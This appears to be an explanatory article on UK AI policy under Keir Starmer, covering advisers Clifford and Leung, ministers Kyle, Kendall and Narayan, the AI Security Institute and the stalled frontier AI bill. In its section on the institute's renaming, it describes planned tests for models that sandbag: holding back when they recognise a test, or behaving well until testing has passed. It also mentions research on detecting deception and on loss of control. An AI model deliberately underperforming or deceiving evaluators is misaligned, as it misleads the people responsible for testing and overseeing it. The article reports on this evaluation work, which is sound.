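# Keir Starmer's AI advisers and ministers: Matt Clifford, Peter Kyle, Liz Kendall and Jade Leung

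## Who held the posts and what each could decide

Keir Starmer led a Labour government in the United Kingdom from July 2024 to July 2026. Six people held the posts that dealt most directly with artificial intelligence. Peter Kyle and then Liz Kendall ran the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which led on AI policy. Feryal Clark and then Kanishka Narayan served under them as junior ministers for AI. Starmer's own adviser on AI was first Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, and then Jade Leung, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI.

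Much of what follows concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies make them. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 was well behind it by 2026. Frontier risk is severe harm that such models could cause or enable, for instance by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical or biological weapon. It also includes loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The term doesn't cover AI risks such as biased hiring software and lost jobs.

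### The department and the institute

Starmer's ministers inherited the two bodies that mattered most here from Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister until July 2024. Sunak created DSIT in 2023 to help make Britain a "science and technology superpower", Heloise Dunlop writes in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, a think tank. Labour then expanded the department. According to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, one of the new government's first decisions was to move the Government Digital Service and an in-house AI unit, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, from the Cabinet Office into DSIT.

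The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests frontier AI. It started as the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Sunak's government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It took its current name in February 2025. AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* attributes the launch to the need for technical expertise inside government to act responsibly on the technology. AISI was part of DSIT, as Tevye Markson notes in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025), so it was not an independent watchdog. Its job was to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop and test ways of reducing them. It does not license models but evaluates them, using structured tests of what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold.

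### Secretary of state, junior minister, adviser

According to T-VINE, a news outlet that reported Clark's appointment, British ministers have three ranks. The highest is secretary of state, followed by minister of state and then parliamentary under-secretary of state. At DSIT, Kyle and Kendall held the highest rank, and Clark and Narayan held the lowest.

A secretary of state sits in the Cabinet and has "overall responsibility" for the department, according to the official description of the post, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*. Under Kyle and Kendall, that included AISI. A secretary of state can also bring a bill, the draft of a new law, to Parliament if Cabinet colleagues agree and the government's business managers find time for it. DSIT was the natural place for a bill on frontier AI to start. Labour had pledged in 2024 to put binding rules on the few companies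 that develop the most powerful models, and Kyle and Kendall were better placed than anyone except Starmer to deliver those rules or let them drop.

The junior minister held the detailed brief. Clark's official biography, *Feryal Clark MP*, lists AISI, AI regulation, AI ethics, large-scale computing, "AI opportunities", cybersecurity, digital identity, online public services and the Copyright Tribunal. Narayan's brief, set out in *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, kept AISI and AI opportunities and added online safety and semiconductors. It had no separate line for AI regulation, but Members of Parliament continued to ask him about it. In February 2026 he was the witness at a session of *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), an inquiry by the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

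Answering parliamentary questions is a large part of a junior minister's work, and often the questions are addressed to someone else. In July 2024 a parliamentarian asked Kyle whom he had appointed to various roles and on what terms, and Clark replied in September. When the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked in the Commons what the secretary of state was doing to help ensure that companies develop AI responsibly, Narayan answered, as Parallel Parliament's *6 Kanishka Narayan debates involving the Cabinet Office* shows. Ministers answering this way speak for the government, so Clark's and Narayan's statements in Parliament are good evidence of the official line at the time but much weaker evidence of what either privately believed.

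No statute gives the prime minister's AI adviser any powers. The adviser cannot introduce a bill, make regulations or answer for the government in Parliament, and depends on ministers to take the advice.

Kyle appointed Clifford in July 2024 to lead the review that became the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations for AI-led growth. Clifford was not paid for this work, according to Clark's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). On 13 January 2025 the government published the plan and named him the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser. Under the terms in the official notice, *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025), he reported directly to both Starmer and Kyle, brought together a team across No 10 (the prime minister's office) and DSIT, and was again unpaid.

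The notice gave Clifford four tasks. Three were to advise on policies to grow the AI industry and spread the use of AI, on attracting talented people and founders to Britain, and on strengthening the country's own AI capability. The other was an "ambassadorial role" inside and outside government, including with the leading AI companies. Frontier risk does not appear in any of the four. Clifford, who had written the recommendations, now advised ministers on carrying them out. Where his public statements in the job dwell on growth, they reflect what Starmer had asked him to work on.

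Leung's remit was wider. Her job, according to the official notice *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), was to help Britain "unlock the benefits and prepare for the impacts of transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change the economy and society on a vast scale. She too reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Unlike Clifford, she split her time between No 10 and AISI, where she remained chief technology officer. She could therefore advise Starmer on what advanced models might do while helping to run the body that tested them.

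According to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025), Leung earned a doctorate in AI governance at Oxford and spent almost three years at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, before joining OpenAI in 2021. She rose to governance lead there and joined the British government in October 2023. Clifford, who later moved to the AI company Anthropic, welcomed her as "a major upgrade on the last AI adviser".

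### The dates

The government biographies *The Rt Hon Liz Kendall MP* and *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* give the exact dates of the two ministers' appointments. Clark's biography gives "Wednesday 9 July 2024", but 9 July was a Tuesday. The official list of technology secretaries gives only years for Kyle. UKTN's *Who is new Tech Secretary Liz Kendall?* (2025) dates his start to Labour's arrival in power in July 2024, and the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE, 2025) dates his move to the business department to 5 September 2025. Computer Weekly reported that Clark left government in the same reshuffle.

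Press accounts disagree about when Clifford left. Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister’s AI adviser* dates his departure to June 2025, but that was when it was announced. On 20 June, Frank Hersey reported in *UK prime minister’s national AI blueprint advisor Matt Clifford steps down* (2025) that Clifford had confirmed he would leave at the end of July, after what he called a year-long "tour of duty". A family member was ill, and he wanted to spend more time with them. Markson, writing in August after Clifford had left, also gives the end of July. The official notice of Leung's appointment does not mention Clifford, so the date rests on his own statement and Markson's report.

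| Person | Post | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Kyle | Secretary of state, DSIT | July 2024 | 5 September 2025 |
| Feryal Clark | Junior minister for AI and digital government | 9 July 2024 | September 2025 |
| Matt Clifford | Lead reviewer, AI Opportunities Action Plan | July 2024 | January 2025 |
| Matt Clifford | Prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser | 13 January 2025 | End of July 2025 |
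| Jade Leung | Prime minister's AI adviser | 15 August 2025 (announced) | End of September 2026 |
| Liz Kendall | Secretary of state, DSIT | 5 September 2025 | 20 July 2026 |
| Kanishka Narayan | Junior minister for AI and online safety | 7 September 2025 | 20 July 2026 |
| Kanishka Narayan | Minister of state for AI | 20 July 2026 | In post |

All three posts changed hands within about six weeks in the summer of 2025. Of the two ministers, Clifford worked only with Kyle, while Leung worked with Kyle for three weeks before Kendall took over. If the government's position on AI changed that autumn, the dates alone don't show which newcomer was responsible.

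### What Andy Burnham changed

Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced Starmer on Monday 20 July 2026 and reshuffled most of the government within the week, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*. Kendall lost her post that Monday. Kyle, who was by then business secretary, also lost his, and the official list, *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), names both among those who left government.

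Burnham also abolished DSIT. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, a government fact sheet published on 22 July, science and innovation joined the business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. On 24 July, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) specified that AISI was in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also includes No 10.

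A new AI Taskforce sits in the same office as AISI, with a remit to transform public services and spread growth. Its chair is Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser who had left his post as science minister only days before. He reports to Burnham, while the taskforce itself reports to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, and to Narayan. The same announcement says Narayan leads the taskforce. In August the government appointed a civil servant, Ollie Ilott, to run it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

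Narayan was the only one of Starmer's four AI ministers to gain from the change. He rose one rank, to minister of state, and now attends Cabinet without being a full Cabinet minister. Ana-Maria Stanciuc's headline, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026), is right about his place at Cabinet meetings but overstates his rank. He has no department of his own and works in two, under Louise Haigh at the Cabinet Office and Jonathan Reynolds at the business department.

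Burnham's government defends the break-up of DSIT by arguing that technology underlies every industry and public service and so should not be confined to one department. Dunlop calls the break-up a mistake, partly because reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and DSIT had only just recovered from its own creation. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026), James Ball, a fellow at the website Tech Policy Press, wrote that with AI spread over so many offices, it was unclear how much of it the minister for AI would oversee from day to day. Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* reported that two weeks after DSIT's abolition, MPs on the Commons science committee were still asking which minister had which brief.

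The government has since formally answered the MPs' question. Narayan's official biography lists AI strategy, the AI Taskforce and AISI under his Cabinet Office job, and AI policy, Sovereign AI and semiconductors under his business one. Responsibility for frontier risk is therefore fairly clear, with one minister answering for both the testing body and the strategy. But Dunlop's point about the split still holds, because the Government Digital Service and the AI incubator, which Narayan would need to bring AI into public services, belong to the culture department.

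Leung stayed on as adviser for about ten weeks after Starmer left office. On 23 September 2026 the government announced that she would step back from both full-time roles, adviser and chief technology officer, at the end of the month "due to personal circumstances" (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Narayan credited her with securing an AI agreement between Britain and Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones. If even part of this tribute is accurate, an adviser without formal powers could achieve a good deal, though farewell tributes tend to be generous.

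The same announcement promised a new adviser "in due course". A month later Burnham was still looking, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. The job would cover frontier AI, the use of AI in public services, and AI's effect on work, especially for new graduates looking for junior professional jobs. By early December 2026 the government had not named anyone.

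## Clifford and Kyle on growth and the change from safety to security

### Clifford's warnings in 2023

Clifford came to AI policy from business, having co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people start technology companies and invests in them. From 2022 he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (Aria), a public body that funds high-risk science. By June 2023 he was advising Sunak on the Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI, according to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023).

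That month Clifford told TalkTV that people could already use AI to create "new recipes for bio weapons" or to launch large cyberattacks. The National's *AI systems could kill many humans in two years without regulation* (2023) quotes him as saying that the models he expected within two years could pose threats that "could kill many humans, not all humans". Headline writers shortened this to AI killing many people within two years. Clifford replied that the headlines did not reflect his views, according to the IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*.

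His complaint was mostly fair. He had described what people might do with more capable models and urged governments to start thinking about regulation before those models arrived, which is different from forecasting mass deaths. Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years, warns Sunak adviser* reported that he also put the idea of AI overtaking human intelligence in two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum". But he had himself used the phrase about many deaths and given the two-year horizon.

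Clifford was one of Sunak's two representatives for the Bletchley Park summit from August to November 2023. He joined AISI's advisory board the day after the summit ended, according to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*. Six days after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he told MPs what its organisers had meant by safety. The first part of his definition concerned misuse: what powerful systems can do, who can access them and how to limit that access. The second concerned whether a system does what its user intended.

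Clifford used the word "safety" broadly. Asked whether a biased AI was a safety risk, he said he thought it was, and he counted election interference and misinformation as safety risks too. At the summit, AISI staff had shown delegates a model that gave less ambitious advice when cues in the conversation suggested that the user was working class. But Clifford conceded that there was still international disagreement about whether bias and discrimination counted as safety issues.

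Clifford was calmer about existing models than he had been on television. He told the MPs that the risk from them was "relatively low", and that nobody yet knew whether a model could help someone plan a biological attack from start to finish. He was worried about the next generation. OpenAI's GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. He expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment, and to have capabilities that their makers could not predict.

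Clifford argued that the state should test models because companies lack the secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that the most serious tests require, and because competition would push them to cut testing short. Nine leading developers had agreed at the summit to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. Clifford called this a "huge step forward" but admitted that the companies could in theory abandon it the next day. He later joined one of the nine, Anthropic. A week after that, in September 2026, the company declined to submit its latest model to AISI, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

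### The argument of the AI Opportunities Action Plan

Clifford's next government job was about growth. He wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) as an independent report, though Clark (2025) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that Clifford "regularly updated ministers" while drafting it. In the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer endorsed the report on the day it was published and promised to take its recommendations forward.

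Clifford's argument starts from the claim that, if progress kept up its recent pace, AI would by 2029 be "a dominant factor in economic performance and national security". As evidence, he wrote that developers used 10,000 times as much computing power to train the frontier models of 2024 as they had for those of 2019. He estimated that AI could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030.

That number is weak support. Its footnote cites *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report by the consultancy Public First, rather than an official estimate. It is also an estimate of what Britain could gain by using AI, whoever makes it, so it doesn't support the case that Britain should make its own. Kyle himself gave a reason for caution about the forecast of rapid progress when he told PoliticsHome that none of the people building frontier models could tell him what their technology would do in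 three months. Clifford's answer to such doubts was that today's models would bring large benefits even if progress slowed.

He then turned from growth to control. The people and countries that decide how AI systems work and what values they reflect will have "huge influence over our lives", he wrote, and if Britain had no stake in the technology, those decisions could be made entirely abroad. Britain should therefore be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". He had used almost the same words to the MPs in 2023, but then he was raising an open question about fairness between countries. He asked whether it was right for so few companies to hold so much power, and where poorer nations fitted in. By 2025 he was treating control of AI as a race that Britain should try to win.

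Events in 2026 supported Clifford's view that buyers are in a weak position. When the United States restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Koopman (2026) reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* that White House officials saw "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, concluded that Britain could not rely on its allies. Buyers may still have some say. Clifford himself called the government's purchasing power a "huge lever" and AISI a growing source of international influence, and Britain had both without owning a frontier company, but neither got it an exemption in June 2026.

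Clifford's remedy was to build computing capacity, spread the use of AI through the economy and back national champions. He recommended expanding the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers for researchers, at least twentyfold by 2030. He estimated that a pound spent on chips in 2030 would buy eight times as much computing as before, so the expansion would cost far less than twenty times as much. But he also assumed that the computing needed for AI would keep growing fourfold a year. Over five years that is roughly a thousandfold, which would leave the expanded public machines much further behind the frontier than the old ones were, though they could still be useful to universities and startups. Clifford acknowledged that most of the remaining capacity would have to come from private data centres. He also proposed AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get faster planning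 approval and easier access to power.

Clifford wanted departments to spread the use of AI by looking for promising tools, trying them out cheaply and rolling out the ones that worked, a sequence he called "Scan, Pilot, Scale". This is the least contested part of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, but it also adds most to Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers if no British ones are good enough.

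Clifford's boldest idea was to create national champions. He asked for a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, that could invest in companies, set up joint ventures, and offer firms computing power and public data in return for influence over how they govern frontier AI. His models were Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, "not the 'invisible hand'". The Stack reported that in June 2025 the government allocated £2 billion to the Plan, including up to £500 million for this unit. The figures Clifford gave MPs in 2023 imply that a single leading model could cost up to $6 billion, and the unit's whole allocation was about a tenth of that. It could not pay for a British rival to OpenAI, but it might be enough to help specialist firms in fields such as AI for science, which Clifford did suggest backing.

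It was also unclear what "sovereign" meant. Some senior figures in the data centre industry said this left the way forward uncertain. The Stack remarked that it was unclear whether the unit's investments would include British-built models or computing hardware based in Britain. Clifford listed DeepMind among Britain's "local winners", although Google owns it. A laboratory in London brings jobs and expertise, but its American owner would still have to obey American restrictions.

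Clifford called investing in AI an "asymmetric bet" because he thought investing too little was much riskier than investing too much. This comparison leaves out the harm that the technology itself might do. The Plan doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, though he had warned about both on television nineteen months earlier. He presented agents, AI systems that plan and act towards a goal by themselves, only as a sign of how much more was possible.

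eWeek said that the Plan scarcely mentioned safety. That is too harsh, because one of the 50 recommendations was to keep funding and expanding AISI, including its research on testing models. In the same passage Clifford called it essential to clarify quickly how the government would regulate frontier models. He added a condition: a top priority of any such regulation should be to preserve the trust and collaboration that AISI had built up. AISI needed the companies' goodwill to test their models at all, so the condition made sense, but it also gave the companies an argument against any rule they disliked.

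Clifford recommended that the regulators of particular industries, such as medicine and finance, get more money for AI expertise and run more trial schemes in which firms can test products under relaxed rules. He wanted every regulator to report each year on how it had enabled AI-driven growth, but did not propose a similar annual report on the harms it had prevented. If these measures failed, he said ministers should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" and legal power to license AI products in place of the usual regulator.

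### What changed when safety became security

A month after the Plan came out, Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The British government denied that it was following the United States, according to eWeek. Days later, on 14 February 2025, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.

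In 2023, "safety" covered almost every risk from AI. eWeek quotes AISI's founding aim of exploring "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. Kyle used "security" for a shorter list of severe dangers to the public and the state: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime and the loss of human control.

Kyle dropped bias and freedom of speech from AISI's work. Freedom of speech was an odd thing to drop, since AISI's founding aim had been to study misinformation, not speech as such. He probably meant misinformation. Ten days later he explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee. He wrote that other DSIT programmes would deal with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. As he described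 them, none of those programmes tests frontier models, so it is hard to see who in government was to take over testing them for bias.

Kyle added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. AISI would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on models whose scientific abilities could have military uses. He also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including open models, which anyone can download and alter.

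AISI continued its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the limits on its power stayed in place. Kyle told the conference that the tests were "not a barrier to market access".

Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* quotes a statement in which Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". That was untrue of its work on bias. The claim is harder to assess for loss of control. For example, a model that can help design a weapon might work out that it is being tested and deliberately perform badly, so that its testers pass it as harmless. Because no hacker, criminal or hostile state is involved, someone who thinks of security as protection against enemies could easily decide that this was a technical fault outside AISI's remit.

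Kyle wrote to Onwurah that the risks might come not only from malicious people "but from the models themselves", a warning he took from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published after its renaming, goes further. It sets out planned tests for three forms of sandbagging, the term researchers use when a model deliberately underperforms. A model might misbehave so rarely that a limited number of tests would miss it. It might behave well until it had evidence that the date of any pre-release test had passed. Or it might recognise a test and hold back. AISI was also studying how to detect this deception by monitoring a model's written reasoning or finding signs of dishonesty in its internal workings.

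A later account from inside AISI gives some evidence that the planned work was done. Geoffrey Irving, its departing chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that by the end he was spending about a fifth of his time on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and most of the rest advising teams across the institute, with a focus on catastrophic risk. He also wrote that loss of control is a harder subject than misuse, partly because experts still disagree widely about how plausible it is. Another reason is that when AISI began its research on controlling AI systems, no developer had defences for it to attack, so its researchers had to simulate them.

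Kyle's claim therefore holds for the hard case. The agenda covers even more than his speech did. One of its six risk areas, new in 2025, is AI's effect on society, including job losses and the mass spread of AI-generated content. Bias and discrimination are not among the six.

eWeek called the renaming a significant departure from AISI's original mandate and placed it in a wider turn towards business and the United States. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said that its focus had been on security "from the start". Clifford's evidence of 2023 gives both sides something. He said that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, as Hogarth would have it, but he also defended bias as a proper part of safety, and AISI's own staff had presented research on it.

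In Munich, Kyle gave a stronger warning about AI than his critics tended to notice. He said that losing control of advanced AI, and above all of artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be "catastrophic" and that "it must be avoided at all costs". AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He gave no date for its arrival, saying only that the "glimmers" of agents acting by themselves were already visible. His policy did not match his language, because AISI's tests could not delay a product's release. Without the law on frontier AI that Kyle was still promising at the time, AISI could only ask the developer of a dangerous model to act.

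On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, an American company. The new Sovereign AI unit, which was meant to support British champions, had arranged the agreement as one of its first acts. Anthropic would explore how its assistant, Claude, could improve public services, and would continue working with AISI on tests. Anthropic says it has since begun developing an assistant for the public with the government, following the "Scan, Pilot, Scale" stages of Clifford's Plan.

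### Clifford's investments and his move to Anthropic

Clifford had money in the industry he was advising the government to support. The register of his interests lists 40 direct investments (one since sold), six private funds and four investments held through a partnership. The investments include Helsing, a German company that makes military AI, and the San Francisco Compute Company, which trades in computing power. DSIT first published the register in October 2024, about three months after he started work on the Plan. In February 2025 it recorded that he had sold his shares in Faculty, a British AI company, six weeks after the government adopted his recommendations.

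As an adviser, Clifford could make no new investments in AI, had to stay out of public procurement decisions and had to leave any discussion in which he had a financial interest. These rules work well when a decision favours one company, but less well for a national strategy to buy from AI startups, invest in them and give them cheap computing power, which could help many of his holdings at once. This doesn't show that he wrote the Plan for his own benefit, and a person with no stake in the industry would probably have known much less about it.

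Clifford kept the chair of Aria when he left the adviser's post in 2025, and said he meant to spend his career "making AI go well for the UK and the world", according to *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister’s advisor on AI* (Nugent, 2025). On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, in charge of its dealings with governments outside North America. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported that he wrote that people everywhere wanted "real agency" over how AI is built and used, and that Anthropic took that seriously. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) objected that British startups would now be competing against the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who should have been their champion.

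Clifford planned to remain chair of Aria, which funds AI research. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* that Anthropic had told critics he would take no part in Aria business involving the company, and that Aria's executives, not its chair, decide on procurement and on spending within programmes.

In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter to Narayan of 4 September, Onwurah called the double role a "clear conflict of interest". She asked what would protect confidence in Aria's independence, what assessment officials had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and how they would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict could be too serious to manage by having the person leave the room.

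Clifford decided to resign two days later. In public he said he was stepping down so that his new job would not become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). He did not concede that there had been a conflict. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, and Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, thought the facts fitted both versions. The timing favours the Guardian's account, since he had meant to keep the post and gave it up within days of Onwurah's letter.

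On the day Clifford announced his resignation, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked the government in the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) to publish its assessments. Neither Byrne nor Onwurah asked about the government's 2025 agreement with Anthropic, which dated from Clifford's first weeks as Starmer's adviser.

The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied to Onwurah on 18 September. Officials had learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July and agreed safeguards with Clifford in August. Clifford would stay at Aria until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor. Until then, Aria would make no partnerships with Anthropic and would report to the department every fortnight. McDonald did not say how officials had reached their judgement in August, or whether any conflict would be too serious for such safeguards, but he said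 he had asked officials to consider ways of strengthening the process.

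## Kendall and the AI ministers on national control and the promised AI law

### How the promised law slipped

Labour pledged binding rules on frontier AI in its manifesto for the July 2024 election. Such a law would apply to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and a few others, but not to the hospitals, banks and small firms that use their products. The government was more cautious two weeks after the election in the King's Speech, which sets out the laws it intends to pass. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and its list of bills for that session did not include one on AI.

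Kyle was more specific that November, telling a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within the next year, turn the companies' voluntary promises on testing into legal duties, and make AISI more independent of ministers. Clark took the same line in answers to MPs, saying that the rules would be narrow and that DSIT would consult on them.

In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying the promised AI bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June Kyle wanted a larger bill, which would also cover the use of copyrighted work to train AI and would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. Copyright was the most bitterly contested question in British AI policy, so adding it to a short bill on model testing was likely to delay legislation on both, whether or not Kyle intended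 that.

Kendall moved further from the pledge. On 3 March 2026 she gave evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, who had been a DSIT minister under Kyle, asked whether the government still meant to give AISI a basis in law and, if not, what AISI could do to stop a really dangerous model from spreading. Emran Mian, the department's most senior official, replied that AISI relied on collaboration with the companies, which he said had been very successful. Kendall then talked about children and chatbots, and her plan to close a gap in the Online Safety Act. Jones asked if the plan was to go case by case rather than create an overall statutory responsibility, and Kendall said yes.

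Going case by case makes sense for chatbots, because Parliament can see a harm and then change the law, but it works badly for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first case might be a disaster. Neither Kendall nor Mian told Jones what AISI could do if a company ignored its warning.

By September 2026 the government had still not introduced an AI bill (Heaton, 2026, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*). Ministers were, however, bringing forward a law to loosen some rules. In July the business minister Blair McDougall told MPs that he expected AI to feature heavily in the Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill, which would allow regulators to let firms try out products in controlled trials.

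### The argument over a statute

Narayan made the fullest case for waiting on 8 July 2026, twelve days before his promotion, in evidence to the Business and Trade Committee. He said AISI could test the main models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and that no other country outside the United States had that access. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained such access by law. He said Britain had it because the state had built up expertise and worked with the companies, and that anyone who wanted to replace this arrangement should show that the result would be better. He did not rule out a statute "at some point".

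He also doubted how far a British law could reach, because none of the companies was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there, and Chinese developers were releasing capable models that anyone could download. Britain could not keep every dangerous model out, so he thought it would have to make itself less vulnerable to them.

Charlie Maynard, the Liberal Democrat MP questioning him, replied that even the existing access was poor. He said AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time to test them. Narayan disputed this and offered the committee more detail. But his argument depended on the companies' continued cooperation. He had asked MPs in July to judge the voluntary system by its outcome, and by that standard it looked a good deal weaker in September, when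 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI.

Kendall's evidence to the Lords counts against the argument about reach. When Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, was producing sexualised deepfakes, she said the regulator Ofcom would have the government's full backing. Ofcom could fine the company up to 10% of its relevant worldwide revenue or seek to have the service blocked in Britain, and Grok changed. A law on frontier AI could use the same pressure by making independent testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would do less about loss of control, since a model that escaped its developers in an American data centre could harm Britain even if it had never been on sale in Britain.

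Supporters of an AI law want different things from it. In a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, published by Westminster Brief, an MP who had worked for Ofcom recalled that governments had left the internet unregulated to encourage innovation. The MP said a few large companies then took over most of it, and it became less varied and less safe than people might have wanted. This is an argument for regulating AI early, with little detail about which AI to regulate.

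In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a bill. The committee of MPs and peers wanted a single AI regulator and protections covering the whole supply chain. Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and whether people harmed by AI could get redress. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also objected that large developers were free to pass legal liability to the smaller organisations that use their systems. Its bill would be much wider than the one Labour had promised, with frontier risk only a part of it.

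On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) made the proposals closest to the original pledge. The MPs found ten gaps in British law, including that the government has no legal power to demand access to models, developers have no duty to report incidents, and nobody can halt a dangerous release. They argued that the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. At present, if AISI thinks a model is unsafe and its developer disagrees, the developer decides. This is a better argument for a law than any complaint about the quality of AISI's tests, because better tests would not change who decides. The committee admitted that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, and said that Britain would also need an international convention.

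Narayan's public position became less clear as the pressure grew. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Within days, he said at Labour's annual conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*).

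Burnham has since put international principles ahead of a British bill. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs about a letter he had just received from AISI, and Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published the exchange. AISI had written that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham proposed four principles:

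- People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and to intervene.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories.
- AI should serve good ends, which includes keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

He wants to build agreement on them during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. An agreement that included the United States and China would answer Narayan's worry about reach, because it would cover nearly every frontier developer. But a principle on incident reporting doesn't require companies to report anything until a country makes it law. Britain could have passed such a law for companies selling models there at any time since 2024.

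### Kendall's case for AI sovereignty

While the bill waited, Kendall focused mostly on national capability. Kendall (2026) set out an early version of her position on 28 January in *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*, her first speech on AI as secretary of state. She said AI was now "the engine of economic power and of hard power", and that Britain should not depend entirely on other countries for it, especially in defence, finance and healthcare. She thought Britain could win the race to put AI to use and wanted the fastest adoption in the G7, but she did not propose to outbuild the United States or China in data centres. She compared this approach with Britain's at the Olympics, where it won one gold medal in 1996 and 29 in 2012 after putting its money into its strongest sports.

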